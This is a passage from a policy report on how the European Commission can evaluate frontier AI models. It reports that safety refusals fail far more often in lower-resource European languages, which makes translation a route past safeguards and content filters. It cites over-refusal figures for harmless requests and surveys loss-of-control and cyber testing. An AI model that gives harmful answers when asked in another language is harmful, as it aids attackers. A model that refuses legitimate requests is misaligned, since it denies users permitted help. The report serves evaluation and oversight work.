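| German | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| French | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| Polish | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Slovak | 12.2% | 2.4% |
| Czech | 13.0% | 2.8% |
| Lithuanian | 15.4% | 4.9% |
| Slovenian | 33.7% | 7.4% |
| Latvian | 34.6% | 5.6% |

The smaller model was almost as safe in German as in English, but it was more than 50 times as likely to give a harmful answer in Latvian. An evaluator who tested it only in English, German and French might reasonably have concluded that its safeguards worked across Europe.

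The researchers generated the requests separately in each language, so the Latvian ones may have been harder to refuse. That probably isn't the main explanation, because the larger model refused most of them. Krasnodębska and colleagues also cite a 2024 study of all 24 official EU languages, which found that attacks on GPT-4o and Mistral Large 2 tended to succeed more often in languages with fewer training resources.

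Training can close much of the gap. The researchers took a version of the larger model that no longer refused harmful requests and trained it to refuse again. Trained only in English, it still gave harmful answers to 19.8% of requests in Slovenian, compared with 1.5% when trained in all 12 languages. But the 12-language training used 12 times as many examples, so the improvement may not be due entirely to the variety of languages.

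### How an English failure rate can mislead

Suppose a chatbot built on the smaller Llama model receives 10,000 harmful requests, almost all in English, and fails as often as the model did in the test.

| Language | Harmful requests | Failure rate | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 9,800 | 0.6% | 59 |
| Latvian | 200 | 34.6% | 69 |
| Both | 10,000 | 1.3% | 128 |

Latvian accounts for 2% of the requests but more than half of the harmful answers. A provider that tested only in English would expect about 60 harmful answers, less than half the real number. A provider that tested both languages could still hide the problem by reporting only the overall rate of 1.3%.

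The overall rate also depends on people using their usual language. Someone planning an attack can choose a language, so for serious misuse the highest failure rate matters more than the average. The Frontier Model Forum advises evaluators to report results for each language instead of combining them into one score.

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar case with languages from outside Europe. The smaller Llama model gave no unsafe answers to 75 prompts in English, but 35 unsafe answers to 375 prompts (9.3%) in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. If its true failure rate in English had also been 9.3%, it would have had less than a one in a thousand chance of no failures in 75 independent prompts.

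### Weapons and cyber risks

English-language tests of a model's capabilities are more useful to European regulators than English-language tests of its safeguards. If a model can take over a simulated company network when evaluators instruct it in English, it also threatens companies in Tallinn. English-language tests may understate the danger, because some technical knowledge is available mainly in other languages.

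A model's refusal in English is weak evidence that it would refuse the same request in Estonian. UK AISI found that an expert needed more than seven hours to defeat one model's biological safeguards, but this doesn't show how long the same work would take in other languages.

The weakness may be in the model or in separate filters that check requests and answers. The Frontier Model Forum says it is still unclear which is responsible and recommends testing the model and the finished product separately. ML6's *Language is the weakest link in AI security* (2026) reported that filters from Cisco, Amazon, Google and Microsoft performed worse in Dutch and German than in English. ML6 is a consultancy that may gain business from such warnings, but if its results are right, even widely spoken EU languages have weaker protection.

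Testing weapons risks in all 24 official EU languages would be difficult. Evaluators need people who are both native speakers and experts in the relevant science, and there are probably few Maltese-speaking specialists in nerve agents. In uplift studies, the comparison group should also be able to search for information in the language being tested. If less information is available in Hungarian than in English, a model could give more uplift to people who read only Hungarian than to people who read English.

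### Worse service

Uneven refusals can also make a model less useful to honest people. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) tested small models in French and German on harmless requests that sound dangerous, with and without an introduction that placed the requests in the context of a supreme court. With the introduction, Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate for requests about violence rose from 15% to 40% in French and from 13% to 54% in German. Apertus, a Swiss model, showed a strong effect in French but a much weaker one in German. A court clerk might therefore find the same model less helpful in one of Switzerland's official languages than in another.

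Language doesn't always make much difference to test results. RealityTest, the British test of whether models admit to being AI, covers English, Spanish, French, Mandarin and Hindi. AISI found that language explained only 1% to 3% of the variation in models' answers, far less than the wording of the question did. But all five are among the world's most widely spoken languages, and the result may not hold for Irish or Estonian. AISI also warns that a narrow set of English questions is a poor guide to how models behave with real users.

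The persuasion experiments on British adults also don't show whether the results hold in other European languages. A model that is less fluent in Polish might persuade fewer people, or it might make more false claims. CAISI's test for Chinese Communist Party narratives gives some reason for caution about generalizing from English, because Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with far more party talking points in Chinese than in English.

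Poor language skills can also make safeguards look better than they are. Vij and colleagues found that models sometimes gave acceptable answers only because they had misunderstood the request. A model that doesn't understand a harmful request in Irish can't do much to help with it. Safeguards in Irish need to improve as models get better at the language, or harmful answers will become more common.

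### Whether the gap is shrinking

Developers can fairly reply that much of this evidence comes from old or small models. *All Languages Matter* (2023) found a significant safety gap between English and other languages in widely used models, but some newer models have almost no gap.

*How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) reports the broadest recent test. It used 200 harmful requests in 60 languages, including all 24 official EU languages, although the Portuguese is Brazilian. It also checked whether models refused similar but harmless requests. The table gives results for seven of the eight models tested.

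| Model | Harmful answers in English | Harmful answers after translation (average) | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0% | 0.4% | 31.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 7.7% |
| Apertus-8B | 8.5% | 10.1% | 10.2% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 0% | 1.9% | 25.1% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0% | 13.7% | 4.6% |

The results for Qwen and GPT-OSS support the developers' reply, but those for Olmo don't. Olmo gave no harmful answers in English but failed 13.7% of the time after translation, though it is newer than Llama 3.3, which did worst in English. A model's age therefore doesn't reliably predict whether it has a gap between languages, or even which language is weakest.

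The newer version of Apertus cut harmful answers after translation from 10.1% to 1.9%, but it refused more than twice as many harmless requests as the older version. When the researchers tried to defeat its safeguards, it gave harmful answers in 24.6% of cases, compared with 31.8% for the older version. The refusal rates for harmless requests are probably too high for every model, because human reviewers agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked.

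A low average can also hide one weak language. A model that fails 20% of the time in Maltese and almost never in the other languages could still have an average failure rate below 0.4%. Neuwinger and colleagues published results for each language, so regulators can check for this.

All eight models in the study are open. The leading closed models may no longer have this gap, and their developers could show that by publishing failure rates for each official EU language.

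## What the European Commission can borrow and what it must test itself

The Commission has little reason to repeat every British cyber test, but it may need to test models in Maltese itself because foreign evaluators are unlikely to do so. How much it can borrow depends on how EU law allows it to use foreign results and on whether British and American evaluators can test new models in time.

### How a foreign result can enter EU supervision

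The simplest way for the Commission to get UK or US test results is through the model's provider. When signatories of the Code send the AI Office a Model Report, they must include any external evaluators' reports that their confidentiality obligations allow them to share. If UK AISI or CAISI gave a developer its results in confidence, the AI Office may never receive them.

A British or American test could also count as the external evaluation that Appendix 3.5 of the Code usually requires. The evaluator must be qualified, independent of the provider and able to test the risk in question. UK AISI's cyber tests might satisfy this for cyber offence, but the provider would still need an external evaluator for harmful manipulation. If the provider searches early and finds nobody qualified, the Code lets it proceed without an external evaluation, so a shortage of manipulation evaluators would weaken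 the EU's system.

The third route is an evaluation under Article 92 of the AI Act. The AI Office carries out the evaluation itself or through independent experts whom the Commission appoints. A finished foreign report can't serve as an Article 92 evaluation.

| Route | What it demands | What a British or American result can do |
|---|---|---|
| Model Report | The provider has the report and is free to share it | Show the AI Office what to ask about |
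| External evaluation under Appendix 3.5 | A qualified evaluator, independent of the provider, tests the risk | Help the provider meet its commitment for that risk |
| Evaluation under Article 92 | The AI Office or its appointed experts do the testing | Give the AI Office a reason to start its own evaluation |

Suppose UK AISI finds that a new model can take over Cooling Tower, its simulated industrial control system. The provider attaches the result to its Model Report and says its safeguards would stop a real attacker. The AI Office can ask for proof and, if the answer is poor, have its own experts attack the safeguards. Only the evaluation by those experts could justify measures against a systemic risk under Article 93. The AI Office would know from UK AISI's result what to examine, which could save it months of work, but the Commission would still need people able to run a demanding cyber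 test.

### Whether a foreign government body qualifies

The AI Office has been working out who counts as a qualified external evaluator. At an online workshop on 15 July 2026, it presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposed system for scoring evaluators. In October, it published its response to their comments and warned that its views may change.

The European Commission says in *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* that evaluators should have expertise in the relevant risk, have the skills to test for it, and be free from the provider's "managerial, financial or operational influence". The Commission doesn't say in its announcement whether a foreign government body can qualify, but these criteria don't rule one out. The Commission says the AI Office's existing network of evaluators includes public bodies as well as companies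 and research institutions.

UK AISI would probably score well because it has more experience than almost any private evaluator and taxpayers fund it. But it depends on developers' goodwill for access, which could make it reluctant to embarrass them.

CAISI is also financially independent of the companies it tests, but its instructions include opposing "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. A scoring system that checks only for the provider's influence would miss this conflict of interest. The AI Office could address it by asking evaluators to name anyone who can block publication of their results, a reasonable request given reports that American officials blocked some of CAISI's assessments.

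Qualifying under the Code wouldn't make either body eligible for work under Article 92. In the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) for the July workshop, the AI Office said it didn't intend to discuss the requirements for Commission-appointed experts. The Act sets these requirements separately, and they include independence from any provider of AI models. The Commission could perhaps appoint individual British specialists, but it would be awkward to ask another government's employees to investigate a company on the EU's behalf.

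### The White House's request to go first

Even a well-qualified evaluator needs access to the models. On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the request came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. It reportedly affected models the two companies had launched on 22 September, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol.

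A senior American official told Politico the reason was that "they're American companies" and said the same policy applied to every new frontier model. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) also reported this explanation. If the policy was old, it hadn't previously stopped UK AISI from testing models before release.

The White House soon backed down. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in the Straits Times, cited an 11 October Telegraph report that developers could again give Britain early access. Neither company had commented when Reuters published, nor had the president's representatives. Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026) called the reversal "a big win for the UK" and reported that Britain was preparing to push for international regulation.

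The interruption lasted only 17 days, but it could have left a European regulator waiting for UK AISI's results while people were already using the new models. By 11 October the models had been out for 19 days. If UK AISI had begun a 20-day evaluation the next morning, counting business days as the Code does, it would have finished on 6 November, more than six weeks after the launch.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute can no longer take privileged access for granted. The same is true of anyone who depends on its results. The Commission's legal position is firmer because it can demand access under Article 92. But an American developer could still face a White House request that conflicts with the Commission's demand, and even a short delay might last past a model's release date.

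### The plan for a European evaluation capacity

In July 2026, the European Commission called it "a matter of urgency" to bring some of the world's evaluation expertise into the EU. In its cybersecurity plan, the Commission promises a call for an EU evaluation capacity in 2027 that "must include cybersecurity". The new evaluators would test models and safeguards for the AI Office, and providers could also choose them for external evaluations under the Code. They wouldn't certify that a model complies with the law.

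The plan mentions biotechnology "and other areas" as further subjects for the evaluators but does not require any of them, so a bidder could apparently meet the stated minimum with a team made up entirely of hacking specialists. An emphasis on hacking is natural in a cybersecurity plan, but this is also the EU's main promise of permanent capacity for frontier testing.

Under the plan, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, are due to develop a secure platform by the end of 2026 for testing AI on tasks such as finding and fixing software flaws. The Commission says the platform isn't for checking whether models comply with the AI Act. A hospital might use it to find out whether a model can protect its network, but the AI Office needs to know whether the model could help an attacker.

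The Commission also plans a guide to how developers should share powerful cyber models with European organisations, including what to do if a company or a foreign government withdraws access. The White House's request two months later showed why such a plan was needed. But the guide won't create new obligations for developers.

ENISA has meanwhile negotiated access to some models. On 10 September 2026, a Commission spokesman said that Anthropic had given the agency access to Mythos 5 and that the agency was testing it (The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026). ENISA already had access to OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra.

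This gives the EU first-hand evidence about two of the most capable models. But the EU got Mythos 5 with Anthropic's permission, about three months after the company began sharing it with approved partners in June. ENISA's expertise is in cybersecurity, so its access helps the Commission most with the risk that British and American evaluators have studied best.

### The AI Office's contracts

The AI Office's outside contracts cover a much wider range of risks. In 2025 it invited bids for technical help in six lots, one for each of the Code's four specified systemic risks, one for "sociotechnical" risks and one for software to test AI agents. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* puts the total at €9.08 million. *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, a post encouraging safety researchers to bid, gives the amount for each lot.

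| Lot | Planned amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | €2.00 million | 22% |
| CBRN | €1.80 million | 20% |
| Loss of control | €1.80 million | 20% |
| Harmful manipulation | €1.20 million | 13% |
| Sociotechnical risks | €1.20 million | 13% |
| Software for testing agents | €1.08 million | 12% |

The final amounts may differ slightly, since licitatia.ro's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a tender listing from that July, estimated the total at €9.33 million.

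The sociotechnical lot covers bias, discrimination, and threats to health and freedom of speech, which are similar to the concerns the Code's drafters removed from the compulsory list. The AI Office is therefore paying for tests of risks that signatories may decide not to assess, although signatories would have to consider any findings it published.

The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, sets similar tasks for contractors on all five risk lots. They hold workshops with the AI Office to describe how a harm could happen and at what point a model becomes too dangerous. They then adapt public tests and build new ones that only the Commission can see, so that developers can't train their models to pass them. They may also run uplift studies or attack a model's safeguards on request. The work on danger thresholds is especially useful because foreign test scores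 don't establish how much risk the Commission should accept.

Public information about the winners is incomplete, but two of the lots are well documented. Technopolis Group, a consultancy that helped the AI Office prepare the Code, leads the sociotechnical work, which started in January 2026 and runs until the end of 2028. Its partners include TNO, a Dutch research organisation, and Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit that examines algorithms for bias.

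FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, leads the CBRN lot for three years. Its *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) says the non-profit will also attack models' safeguards as a subcontractor on the harmful manipulation lot, but doesn't name that lot's lead contractor.

The Commission is borrowing American expertise even here. SecureBio, which builds biological tests for FAR.AI's consortium, had already won a CAISI contract for similar work (SecureBio, 2026). It will bring existing tests, such as its Virology Capabilities Test, into the Commission's system and write new ones for threats current tests miss. Sharing a supplier saves money and should make European and American results easier to compare, but it also means the Commission and CAISI could overlook the same danger.

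### Whether the spending fills the gaps

The 2025 contracts fill some of the gaps. €2.4 million (30%) of the €8 million for specific risks goes to manipulation and sociotechnical risks. CAISI has published nothing comparable on either subject, and UK AISI has published little on discrimination since its early career study.

The EU's newer projects share the British and American emphasis on cybersecurity. The evaluation capacity must cover cybersecurity, the testing platform is only for cybersecurity, and ENISA is a cybersecurity agency. Most staff in the AI Office's safety unit have technical backgrounds, "particularly in cybersecurity", according to Pisonero Hernández. This focus is understandable, because models' hacking skills improved alarmingly in 2026. But it puts the newest money and most of the staff expertise into the area where the Commission can already borrow most.

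The sums are also small. The €9.08 million is spread over three years, or about €3 million a year, while UK AISI's reported annual budget is £66 million, more than 20 times as much. The comparison is a little unfair because the AI Office pays its own staff separately. DSIT, then the British technology department, was also considering a much larger contract, worth £19.5 million, for evaluations and human studies on subjects including chemistry, biology, hacking, crime and persuasion.

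Comparing a new model's persuasiveness with its predecessor's would take roughly 3,140 people per language. At an assumed €5 a person, that would cost €15,700 in one language and about €377,000 in all 24 official EU languages, almost a third of the €1.2 million manipulation budget. This excludes researchers' pay, and recruiting enough people could be difficult in smaller languages such as Maltese. The AI Office could therefore afford regular tests in a few languages or a single test in many.

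For other social harms, evidence from after a model's release may be more useful. At a July 2026 meeting with companies that have signed the Code, the AI Office discussed supplementing pre-release tests with information about how people use models, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. Records of real use could show whether users are becoming attached to a chatbot, which a three-week test can't show.

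Closer access to developers could help too. The AI Office plans a January 2027 workshop on embedded evaluations, in which outside evaluators work inside a company for an extended period with much the same access as its employees. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks whether evaluators should see training data, incident records and models that the company uses only internally, and when the company may delay or censor the evaluators' findings.

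Embedded evaluators could study loss of control among AI agents doing a developer's own research, where it might first appear. They could also look for the causes of discrimination in training data. For now there is only a workshop, and the AI Office hasn't committed to requiring such evaluations.

### The case for dividing the work

With so little money, the Commission has good reason to leave most cyber and weapons testing to others. UK AISI already has the simulated networks, and CAISI can call on weapons scientists with security clearances. If the AI Office spent its budget recreating these resources, it would duplicate existing evidence, more slowly and probably less well. It could instead specialise in testing for manipulation and discrimination across European languages, and offer Britain the results in return.

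Duplication also burdens developers, who would have to give several governments access to the same unreleased model and answer much the same questions each time. Staff from the AI Office and the Joint Research Centre have studied how evaluations can be informative "without imposing excessive burden" (European Commission, *New paper in Science*, 2026).

Shared tools make such an arrangement easier. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that several other national institutes, including the American one, already use Inspect, UK AISI's free software for running evaluations. If UK AISI shared the questions from a British test, a European team could rerun the test in Inspect and check the result without designing the test.

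The main objection to borrowing tests is that the Commission would also adopt the priorities of whoever designed them. The designer chooses the threat, the language, the version of the model and what counts as a failure. If the Commission receives a long report on hacking every month and a short one on discrimination every year, officials will spend more time on hacking. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could "neglect the AI harms that most impact people".

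Foreign priorities can also change without notice. CAISI stopped publishing tests for Chinese Communist Party narratives, and British ministers ruled out a focus on bias. A European regulator that relied on either kind of test would have had no say in those decisions.

These objections justify keeping enough expertise to check foreign results, but not rebuilding every foreign test. The Commission could rerun a small sample of British cyber tests each year, and a larger one when it is considering action against a provider. This would keep its testers in practice in case it lost access to British results again. The balance between borrowing results and running its own tests would differ by risk.

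| Risk | What the Commission can borrow | What it should test itself |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | British and American results on what models can do | Safeguards in European languages, and any finding it wants to act on |
| Chemical and biological | Knowledge tests and uplift studies | Safeguards in European languages, and dangerous mistakes in legitimate laboratory work |
| Radiological and nuclear | Very little, because almost nothing is public | Both capabilities and safeguards, perhaps using the Joint Research Centre's nuclear expertise |
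| Loss of control | UK AISI's methods and its account of the July 2026 incident | How models behave inside the companies that build them |
| Harmful manipulation | UK AISI's experimental methods and RealityTest | Each important new model, in several languages, and with officials as well as voters |
| Discrimination and other rights | The design of Britain's early career study | Almost everything else |

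The Commission can still apply this to its largest project, the evaluation capacity, which isn't due until 2027 and so far must cover only cybersecurity. If the Commission also made manipulation and fundamental rights compulsory subjects, bidders would have to hire psychologists, discrimination experts and people who speak Europe's smaller languages.
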